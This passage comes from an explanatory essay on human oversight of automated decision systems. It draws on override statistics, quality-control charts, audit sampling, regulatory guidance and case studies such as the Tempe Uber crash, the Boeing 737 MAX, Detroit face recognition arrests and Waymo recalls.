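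In this experiment, the average error fell from 128 bicycles to 110 when people could make limited adjustments, and was 100 in a third group that always saw the predictions and could change them freely. Bohlen and colleagues attribute the improvement to more people using the model, whose average error was about 80. The results are compatible with those from Zurich, where the alternative to the algorithm was equally accurate, so more people using the algorithm couldn't improve the predictions.

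Allowing overrides thus encourages adoption, which may be good or bad depending on what the system replaces. Suppose 100 benefits offices consider software with an undiscovered fault, and 66 would adopt it if staff couldn't override it, but 73 would if they could. The seven additional offices would expose more claimants to the fault. Staff would have to correct 9.6% of the wrong decisions (7 ÷ 73) to bring the total down to what 66 offices would produce without review. The officers in the earlier worked example corrected less than that, 7.2%. This calculation assumes that offices without the software make no comparable errors and that managers choose as students did. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true.

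### The moral crumple zone

When a reviewed system fails, the reviewer is often the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system may similarly absorb the blame despite having little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

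One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the control panel light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame.

Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. So did the police chief, who called it "sloppy" and said facial recognition had not failed. The officers deserved some of the blame because they could have investigated more carefully. But they had not chosen to introduce the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

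In the opinion piece *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) makes a similar complaint about social media moderators. They are supposed to take responsibility for what stays online, but software chooses which posts they see and the company tells them how to classify each one.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reconstructed the crash.

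| Seconds before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification, including to "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

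Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't properly predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. The one-second delay was meant to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The car was about four metres from Herzberg when the alarm sounded.

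Responding to that alarm could not have prevented the crash, but Vasquez was supposed to be watching the road long before it sounded. Investigators found that Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking at a phone that was streaming a television show. Vasquez's lawyers said their client was only listening to it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

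The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and lacking measures against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Managers could check recordings of drivers' behaviour but rarely did. The board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg was impaired and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

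In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's description, because Vasquez could have watched the road despite having no control over the software, the delay or the size of the crew. Investigators found serious failures by both the driver and Uber, but only the driver was prosecuted. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family and suspend its tests.

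Convicting Vasquez did nothing to make the next test car safer, but Uber's own changes did. By the time it resumed testing, Uber had removed the one-second delay, made the software retain an object's earlier movements, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and put two people in each car. The first three changes protect pedestrians even when nobody in the car is paying attention.

### Nine roles for a person in the loop

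Part of the difficulty at Tempe was that Uber had each driver watch the road, check messages on a screen in the centre of the dashboard and mark events for engineers to study. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers and designers often add a person without deciding what that person is for. They describe nine possible roles, and the last column of the table lists suggested requirements for each.

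| Role | Purpose | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | Independent evidence and time |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Early warning and practice |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Knowledge of how it was reached |
| Dignitary | Spare people from being judged by a machine alone | Time to listen |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Control over the outcome |
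| Stand-in | Show that someone has addressed a concern | Little more than presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Authority to delay |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A job |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Knowledge of the system and its users |

A reviewer may fill several roles, some of which conflict. A benefits officer who listens to each claimant will review fewer files, and so catch fewer errors. If the agency never says which role matters more, the officer will probably prioritize whatever helps meet the productivity target. The job may then shrink to the least demanding role, being a stand-in, while managers and the public still expect the officer to correct errors.

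An unstated role also makes failure hard to detect. An agency that hires an officer to catch errors can insert known errors and count how many the officer finds. If it promises only "human oversight", it has no such test, and it can decide after a serious mistake that the officer was supposed to catch it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to specify the role and then give the person the conditions needed to perform it.

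### Whether blame makes reviewers more careful

There is a reasonable case for making a named person responsible. Someone who may lose a job or face prosecution has a reason to read the file, and anyone harmed by the decision has someone to hold to account. If nobody in particular is responsible, everyone may assume somebody else checked.

In a 2000 follow-up to their flight-task study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants showed less bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The benefit depended on what they were accountable for. A reviewer who answers mainly for clearing the backlog has a reason to read less.

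Responsibility can also encourage people to protect themselves, as with the elected judges who became more willing to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. Even perfectly aimed incentives affect only what the person controls. A benefits officer who fears a reprimand may look harder for duplicate wages, but only the manager can order the software corrected. If the law punishes the officer alone, the manager has less reason to order the correction. Blaming the officer is a problem mainly when it stops people from examining what everyone else did. An agency can hold officers responsible for reading the files and managers for workloads and known faults.

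### Distinguishing substitution from coexistence

Many organisations have both a reviewer and a faulty system, but that doesn't prove they tolerate the fault because they have a reviewer. Critics claim that some would have repaired, limited or withheld the system without a reviewer to point to. Others would have neglected the fault anyway. Under Robodebt, for example, the government removed much of the human checking and still ran an unlawful calculation for years.

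Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that organisations use the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe. They point out that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did. This doesn't show how many companies acted on that incentive or what safeguards they dropped.

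Records from the time of the decision would be better evidence, especially a risk assessment that identifies a fault and gives human review as the reason for not fixing it. The Tempe case comes close. The NTSB's preliminary report in May 2018 said that, according to Uber, emergency braking was off under computer control to reduce erratic driving, and the company relied on the driver to intervene instead. The records don't establish that Uber would have kept the braking on, or kept the car off the road, if no driver had been available, though it seems very unlikely that the company would have tested that car without one.

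One case can't show how common this is. Researchers could compare similar organisations before and after a law starts or stops rewarding human review, to see whether they spend less on testing or launch systems sooner when review counts in their favour. Other rules often change at the same time, as they did in Britain's 2026 reform, so the comparison would also need to include organisations that the change didn't affect.

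An experiment with officials who buy software would be a cleaner test. Researchers could describe a system with a known fault and tell a random half of the officials that staff can override it. If that half approved the system more often than the others did, the result would show that the option to override helps a system gain permission. To show that override also takes the place of repair, researchers would have to find that the same half was less likely to demand a repair first.

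## Finding system faults from overrides and random samples

Officials can demand a repair only if they know about the fault. Every override may point to one, because it marks a decision that an officer thought the software got wrong. The departments behind Robodebt had similar evidence in the tribunal's rulings but no system for using it. Manufacturers have used defect records to find faults in their processes for about a century, and an agency could use its overrides in much the same way.

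### Deming's objection to inspection

In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming told managers to "cease dependence on inspection." When an inspector finds a defective part, the factory has already paid to make it, and the same process will go on making more. Deming wanted managers to improve the process so that it produced fewer defects.

Deming, building on the work of the physicist Walter Shewhart, distinguished between special and common causes of variation. A special cause comes from outside the normal process, like a one-off typing error. A common cause is built into the process and keeps affecting its results. The payroll fault at the invented benefits agency involves both. The supermarket's change of provider is a special cause, which explains why wrong stops jumped in March. The software's failure to discard duplicate reports is a common cause,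 and it will produce more wrong stops whenever another employer changes provider.

Managers can deal with a special cause by finding out what happened and putting it right. They have to change the process to fix a common cause, and urging officers to be more careful won't help much. Deming estimated that 94% of problems came from common causes, but this was a judgment from experience and may not hold for benefit decisions.

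Deming accepted that some work needs full inspection because mistakes are inevitable but intolerable, and gave the calculations of banks and insurance companies as an example. Deming also had a rule for choosing between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing when a process is stable:

*inspect everything if the share of defects > cost of one inspection ÷ cost of one missed defect*

If reviewing a decision costs $10 and a wrong decision does $400 of harm, the agency should review every decision when more than 2.5% are wrong. This threshold assumes that officers catch every error. If they catch only one in three, reviewing every decision is worthwhile only when more than 7.5% are wrong.

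Checking everything can also be unpleasant. In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline answers. These were participants' impressions and don't show which approach catches the most errors.

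### A control chart for overrides

Shewhart invented the control chart to help managers tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation. Suppose the benefits agency's officers review 10,000 decisions a month and usually override 2% of them, or 200. The number will vary from month to month even if nothing has changed. If *p* is the usual override rate and *n* is the number of decisions, the typical size of this variation is:

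*standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000) = 0.14 percentage points*

A control chart usually sets its limits three standard deviations above and below the average, which here gives 1.58% and 2.42%. If the decisions are independent and equally likely to lead to an override, the rate will exceed the upper limit by chance less than once in 40 years. A month with 250 overrides (2.5%) is therefore a good reason to look for a new fault, but a month with 215 (2.15%) is not. A manager who adjusts the software after every small rise will mostly be reacting to chance.

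An override rate below the lower limit also needs explaining. The software may have improved, the officers may have stopped reading the files, or they may have begun protecting their jobs, as elected judges do just before a vote.

The chart can miss a small fault. If the payroll fault causes 60 wrong stops in a month and officers notice half of them, the total rises from 200 overrides to 230, which is within the limits. The agency would do better to chart each large employer separately. If 300 of the month's decisions concern the supermarket's workers, officers would normally override about six of them, and the upper limit would be 13. The 30 extra overrides would raise the total to about 36, well above that limit. More charts mean more false alarms, but with 33 groups of that size the agency could expect only about one a year.

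The software can be faulty even if the override rate holds steady at 2%, because the effects of a fault that was there when the agency started the chart are part of the average. The 200 monthly overrides could be correcting 200 unrelated slips, or one wrong rule could be causing nearly all of them. The agency can tell the difference only if officers record their reasons and someone counts them. If officers give "duplicate wages" as the reason for 120 of the 200 overrides, a programmer knows where to start.

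### What a random sample adds

Override counts leave out the errors that officers miss and include overrides that were themselves mistakes. To estimate how often the software is wrong, the agency can have auditors thoroughly investigate a random sample of the software's outputs, whether or not an officer overrode them.

Suppose the auditors examine 400 outputs and find that 20 are wrong, or 5%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

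*1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 2.1 percentage points*

The true rate is therefore probably between about 3% and 7%. The best estimate is that 500 of the month's 10,000 outputs were wrong, more than twice the number of overrides. If the auditors also check all 200 overrides and find that 160 were right, they can estimate the results of the whole month's review.

| | Officer kept the output | Officer overrode it | Total |
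|---|---|---|---|
| Output was right | 9,460 | 40 | 9,500 |
| Output was wrong | 340 | 160 | 500 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The officers caught about 32% of the wrong outputs, though the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 55%. After their review, 380 decisions were still wrong, including 40 that the officers had changed from right to wrong. An agency that looked only at its 2% override rate might have concluded that its software was 98% accurate.

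The precision depends mostly on how many files the auditors examine and hardly at all on how many decisions the agency makes. A sample of 400 would be nearly as informative for an agency that made a million decisions a month. To halve the margin of error, the auditors would need to examine four times as many files.

Small random samples often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no example of it. In its 2021 recommendation *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, ACUS, which advises US federal agencies on procedure, suggests combining several ways of choosing cases. An agency can sample more heavily from groups with known problems, or pick out cases with particular features. Both approaches are more likely to find the faults the agency is looking for but may miss others. ACUS also warns agencies not to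 judge quality from appeals alone, since people choose whether to appeal. The report behind that advice, also titled *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), gives the example of immigrants, whose likelihood of appealing depends partly on whether they are detained.

Sampling can uncover errors that nobody has disputed. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court may enter a default judgment for the plaintiff. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) report in *The New Due Process* that in one court that already had quality controls, more than 10% of default judgments had legal defects that should have prevented the judgment or substantially reduced the amount.

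Like the officers, auditors need the original wage reports, not just the doubled total. They should also reach their own answer before seeing the software's. Some decisions have no clear right answer, so it helps to give a few files to two auditors separately and see how often they agree.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that an agency able to check only a small sample of decisions by hand could use AI tools to evaluate all of them continuously. People would still need to audit a random sample, because an AI checker that relies on faulty wage records could make the same mistakes as the software it checks.

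### Bank guidance on frequent overrides

American bank regulators treated overrides as evidence about the system in their 2011 guidance on the models that banks use for purposes such as estimating credit risk (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve). The version published by the OCC (2011), which regulates national banks, described an override as a sign that the model has limitations or is in some respect not working as intended. The OCC told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how well they turned out. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, often meant that the model needed revising or rebuilding.

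Successful overrides can thus point to a weakness in the model. If loan officers keep improving on its predictions, they probably have information that the model doesn't use, and the bank may be able to add that information for every applicant. Frequent overrides don't necessarily mean the model is at fault. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, so their overrides were a poor reason to change it. A bank therefore has to track the results of overrides as well as their number.

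In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance doesn't mention overrides, but it still recommends monitoring models, listening to the people who use them, and comparing predictions with outcomes. It sets no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

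The revised guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them. The guidance excludes simple rule-based software too, so it would not advise a bank on a fault such as a fixed rule that double-counted customers' wages. Banks can still analyse overrides, but their regulators no longer specifically tell them to.

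### Drug alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software warns doctors and pharmacists when a prescription may be dangerous, for instance because two drugs interact. Clinicians often prescribe the drug anyway. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

Staff at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia built a dashboard of alerts and overrides across the hospital, and a committee used it to switch off clinically irrelevant drug-interaction alerts in three rounds. *Optimization of drug-drug interaction alert rules in a pediatric hospital's electronic health record system using a visual analytics dashboard* (Simpao et al., 2015) describes the results.

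| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown to pharmacists, per 100 orders | 58.7 | 25.1 |
| Alerts shown to doctors and other prescribers, per 100 orders | 19.7 | 15.1 |
| Share of unchanged interaction alerts that pharmacists overrode | 93% | 86% |

The last row covers alerts the committee left alone. The share of these that pharmacists heeded rose from about 7% to about 14%, which suggests that they paid more attention once there were fewer pointless alerts. Simpao and colleagues found no serious safety incidents linked to the alerts the committee had removed, but such incidents are rare. The study also had no comparison hospital, so other changes over the three years may have contributed to the results.

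The committee judged which alerts were irrelevant instead of removing the ones that clinicians overrode most. That judgment matters because an override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. When the researchers reviewed a sample, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that relied on override rates would have treated these alerts alike and might have switched off warnings that patients needed.

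### Mashaw's case for quality assurance

In the 1970s the American law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that benefits agencies should look for their own errors instead of relying on claimants to challenge them. The US Supreme Court had ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that people were entitled to a hearing before the government stopped their welfare payments. But Mashaw thought hearings and appeals suited claimants who were "aggressive, knowledgeable about the program, and skillful" at presenting facts, and few claimants were. Marcus and colleagues cite a 1965 study in which only two of several hundred people refused aid knew enough about hearings to use one.

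Mashaw proposed that an agency set standards for accuracy, fairness and speed, continually audit its decisions against them, and respond to recurring failures with training, money or extra staff. The agency would then be responsible for finding errors. ACUS endorsed this kind of quality assurance in 1973, and in 2021 it also recommended that agencies report recurring problems to the people who write their rules.

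Mashaw also recognised the limits of the idea. *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) examines Social Security disability claims, which were worth about $30,000 each on average and cost less than $500 to decide. Mashaw found it troublesome to count every error as a $30,000 loss. On that basis, a one-point rise in accuracy would save $300 per claim and justify spending 60% more on administration. But a wrongful denial leaves the money with taxpayers, so the loss to society depends on how badly the claimant needed it. Denying someone who is plainly unable to work does great harm, while in a borderline case either answer may be defensible.

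Mashaw therefore thought it made sense for Social Security's reviewers to concentrate on clear errors. But they reviewed awards too late to correct them and didn't send the errors back to the judges who had made them, so the reviews could do little to fix those cases or improve later ones.

An audit also can't fix inconsistency in borderline cases, where people interpret the standard differently. Mashaw considered deciding claims with a table based on age, education, work experience and remaining ability to work. This would make decisions far more consistent, but a claim might then depend on whether the person was 44 or 45. Mashaw also considered giving each judge a target, such as approving 35% of claims, but thought that making claimants compete for benefits contradicted the purpose of social insurance.

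### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals gave researchers a rare chance to test whether quality review works. Its judges hear appeals from American veterans, mostly over disability payments. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

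Because the selection was random, any sizeable difference between the reviewed and unreviewed decisions would very probably be due to the review. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using data on nearly 600,000 cases. Reviewed decisions were just as likely as unreviewed ones to be appealed and to be reversed in court. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial benefit from review.

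The researchers blame the programme's design. The Board used the attorneys' findings to calculate an "accuracy rate", which it reported to Congress. Every additional error they found would make the Board look worse, so it had a reason to prefer lenient reviewers. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. David Ames had run the Board's quality review office.

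*When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR publication by two of the researchers, reports that the attorneys identified defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate that the court did in the same decisions. The court reversed or sent back three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free. Veterans chose which decisions to appeal, so this isn't the overall error rate, but it shows that the attorneys missed many serious problems.

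The Board reported accuracy rates of 91–95%, which suggests that its attorneys found errors in 5–9% of drafts. Even if the judges had fixed all of those errors, most of the decisions that the court later overturned would have gone out unchanged. The judges were also short of time, and one told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." The Board's output rose by 62% in 2018, to 85,288 decisions, and each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, often with thousands of pages of evidence.

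The study mainly tests whether review improved the decisions that the attorneys reviewed. If the attorneys' findings had led to better training for every judge, the unreviewed decisions would have improved too, and the comparison would not have shown the benefit. So the study doesn't refute Mashaw, who wanted audits to change the whole process. But the Board doesn't seem to have used the attorneys' findings that way. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported that the Board was still checking a random sample of drafts each month but had not fully assessed what caused the common errors.

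In response to a GAO recommendation, the Board developed monthly reports that show judges which of their decisions the court sent back, but the GAO also wants a written plan for finding the underlying causes. The reports may help judges avoid repeating a mistake, but they cover only decisions that veterans appealed. They won't reveal a bad template or an unrealistic quota unless someone looks for a pattern across judges.

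An agency can reduce the Board's conflict of interest by having outsiders measure its accuracy, while the Board's own reviewers look for the causes of errors and suggest fixes. The reviewers would then have less reason to overlook errors.

### Retraining on reviewers' corrections

If an agency's software uses machine learning, retraining the model on officers' decisions would teach it that the errors they missed were correct outputs. The agency would treat each decision that an officer kept as a correct answer and each override as a correction. In the month that the auditors examined, 380 of the 10,000 answers would be wrong, including the 340 errors that the officers missed.

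Suppose a model has learned to recommend stopping payments when wages double, and 300 files contain duplicate wage reports. Officers notice the duplicates in 100 files and restore the payments, but approve the stop in the other 200. If the model is retrained on these decisions and cannot distinguish the files, it will learn to keep recommending stops, because twice as many examples support that answer. If the officers had caught 200 of the 300, it would probably have learned to recommend continuing the payments. Retraining therefore works best on faults that officers already catch most of the time.

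Wrongful overrides cause a different problem when a model is retrained on them. The model could learn one officer's habit of restoring payments whenever the claimant has children, and apply it to claimants whose files that officer never saw. In the mid-Atlantic city, training on judges' overrides could have built their worse judgments into the algorithm. In hospitals, software trained on overrides to suppress alerts could have removed the useful kidney warnings along with the needless allergy ones.

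The agency also has no corrections for cases that nobody reviews. If officers see only proposed stops, training the model on their overrides can reduce the number of stops it proposes, but can't help it detect the overpayments it misses. Over several rounds of retraining, the model could propose steadily fewer stops without becoming more accurate.

Retraining can also make the control chart misleading. As the model learns the officers' habits, the officers will disagree with it less, and the override rate will fall even if both are making the same mistakes. Officers may also defer to the software more as they grow used to it, and the agency would then retrain the model on their approvals as further evidence that it was right.

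Overrides are still useful for deciding what to investigate. Auditors can check a group of similar overrides against the original records and use only the confirmed answers for retraining. They should add a random sample of decisions that officers kept or never saw, and reserve a separate random sample for testing the new model. The 2011 bank guidance recommended running the original and adjusted models side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, the bank was to expect that it would need further changes, or even a complete redesign, before replacing the original.

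## Controls that act on a whole risk class

When an agency finds a fault in its decision software, the repair may take months. Until then, the agency can rely on its officers to catch each error, or it can impose a structural control on every decision exposed to the fault. Structural controls differ in who can order them and how much that person must know before doing so.

### Six kinds of structural control

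| Control | Who can usually order it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or approve deployment | Regulator, elected body or head of the agency | How the system will perform before it has handled a real case |
| Narrow its use | Operator or regulator | Where or when the danger arises |
| Require independent evidence | Lawmakers, a court or the operator | That the output alone is unreliable, and which evidence doesn't derive from it |
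| Block actions in software | Developer or operator | How to describe the forbidden action in terms the software can measure |
| Suspend or recall the system | Operator, regulator or court | For a suspension, that serious harm is likely enough; for a recall, what the repair must change |
| Reopen past decisions | Agency, court or legislature | Which decisions the fault affected, and what the right answers were |

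Narrowing a system's use requires little understanding of the fault. One of Waymo's empty robotaxis detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down, but kept going. On 20 April 2026, the self-driving car company restricted driving at times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the report with the agency on 6 May. It also restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fault that could let cars enter closed construction zones and continue at speed, according to NHTSA.

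A suspension can require even less diagnosis. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of circuit breakers in financial markets, which limit how far prices can move. A circuit breaker can trigger without anyone knowing why prices are falling, but it gives little assurance, because plenty can go wrong while prices stay within the limit.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a limit prevents a certain kind of harm. For example, they can require a self-driving car to stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop safely however hard that car brakes. The software may then choose any manoeuvre that keeps this distance. Engineers can prove such limits work only when they fully understand how the system and its surroundings behave, which is rarely the case in a benefits office.

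Manheim proposes a compromise in which people set the limits and revise them as conditions change, while software monitors the system for unusual behaviour and can stop it until someone has checked it. The invented benefits agency could cap the number of payments its software may stop in a day for workers at any one employer. In March, the stopped payments to the supermarket's workers would reach the cap within hours, and a manager would have to find out why before lifting it. The manager would make one decision about the cap instead of hundreds about individual claimants. Manheim knew of no system of this kind in 2018, so the proposal was untested.

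Software can also block particular actions, as Anthropic's classifier does with dangerous commands from coding agents. *LERA* (Liu, 2026) proposes blocking every action by default until a separate judgment permits it. That would prevent a system from acting without permission, but the paper doesn't address whether the judgment is sound, so a careless manager who approved everything would satisfy the design.

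Reopening past decisions usually requires the most information. Australian officials knew that Centrelink had used an unlawful method to apportion income, but they had to check debts by hand, one at a time, to find the ones affected. An agency that may need to correct its decisions has to keep the original data and a record of which version of the software made each decision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

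Regulators sometimes rely on people to correct a known fault while the manufacturer works on a repair, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do it again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

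Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which involves cutting power to the motor that moves it. But a failed sensor also set off other warnings, which made the problem harder to recognise, and the pilots' manual did not explain MCAS.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered the fault, cut the power and landed safely. Their override saved that flight, but they did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the procedure, and neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned that it had been needed. The next morning a different crew took off in the same plane and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

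On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. The directive was a structural control because it applied to every MAX, but it left MCAS unchanged and relied on pilots to override the software correctly each time.

The FAA estimated in December 2018 that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the software unchanged, according to the 2020 final report of the US House transportation committee. The committee reported that this analysis assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, which is far above the success rate in most of the studies of people checking automated systems. Even that rate was not enough, because a single crew's failure could kill everyone on board.

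The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On the FAA's figures, a crash was unlikely during the months Boeing needed. Fifteen crashes spread over several decades would mean one every two or three years, and fewer at first while the fleet was small. But those figures depended on how often sensors failed and how well crews coped, and the FAA had little experience of either.

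On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The crew had cut the power to the stabiliser, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move it back by hand. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and others had done so.

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with redesigned software. MCAS, which automatically pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is too high, now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't push the nose down harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator for faults that push the nose down. The redesign still relies on pilots to handle some failures, but a single bad sensor no longer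 forces them to counteract MCAS.

### Face recognition in Detroit

Detroit's police arrested the wrong man, Robert Williams, after their software produced a false match. A legal settlement later restricted what they could do with a match, but they didn't redesign the software.

In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photo. Detectives put that photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked Williams.

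The line-up added little evidence beyond the face recognition match. The software searches for people who resemble the person in the image, so a witness comparing the same image with a line-up is likely to choose the person the software found. California's SB 947 has a similar weakness, because it lets a reviewer corroborate a system's output with data that the system itself collected.

Under a June 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition match, or because of a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence connecting a person to the crime before they put that person in a line-up. The police also agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

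The Detroit settlement is stricter than telling detectives to be careful. The city's earlier policy already said that a match was only an investigative lead. But in February 2023, after a face recognition search and a line-up, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. A detective could believe that the line-up had turned the lead into evidence. The settlement rules out that reasoning, and a judge considering a warrant can ask what the independent evidence is.

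It is hard to judge from publicly known wrongful arrests whether the limits have worked, because a suspect may never learn that software picked them out, and an innocent person may plead guilty to get out of jail. It would be more informative if the police published how many searches led to arrests and what independent evidence they had in each case, and if an outsider checked a sample of the files.

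Green would want a ban on police face recognition even if the police complied perfectly with the settlement, because the technology also threatens civil liberties when it is accurate. The settlement makes a false match less likely to lead to an arrest, but it does little for someone who objects to the police searching millions of licence photos at all.

### Waymo's school bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for these buses.

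Waymo had caused the fault with a software update for its whole fleet. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove past the bus. Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the source of most of these dates.

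| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The update reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it, in the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent repair |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a formal recall |
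| 10 December | Waymo files its recall report for 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo owns the fleet and installed the new software before it announced the recall, so no car had to go to a garage. The update stopped cars from treating the need to clear a bus's path as more important than the duty to wait for it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first case, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. Fault detection is supposed to work this way, but outsiders were also watching. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for the federal investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted the violations itself using cameras on its buses.

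#### Violations after the repair

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including one on 12 January, almost two months after Waymo finished installing the repair.

The cause of that violation was at least partly human. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet name a probable cause.

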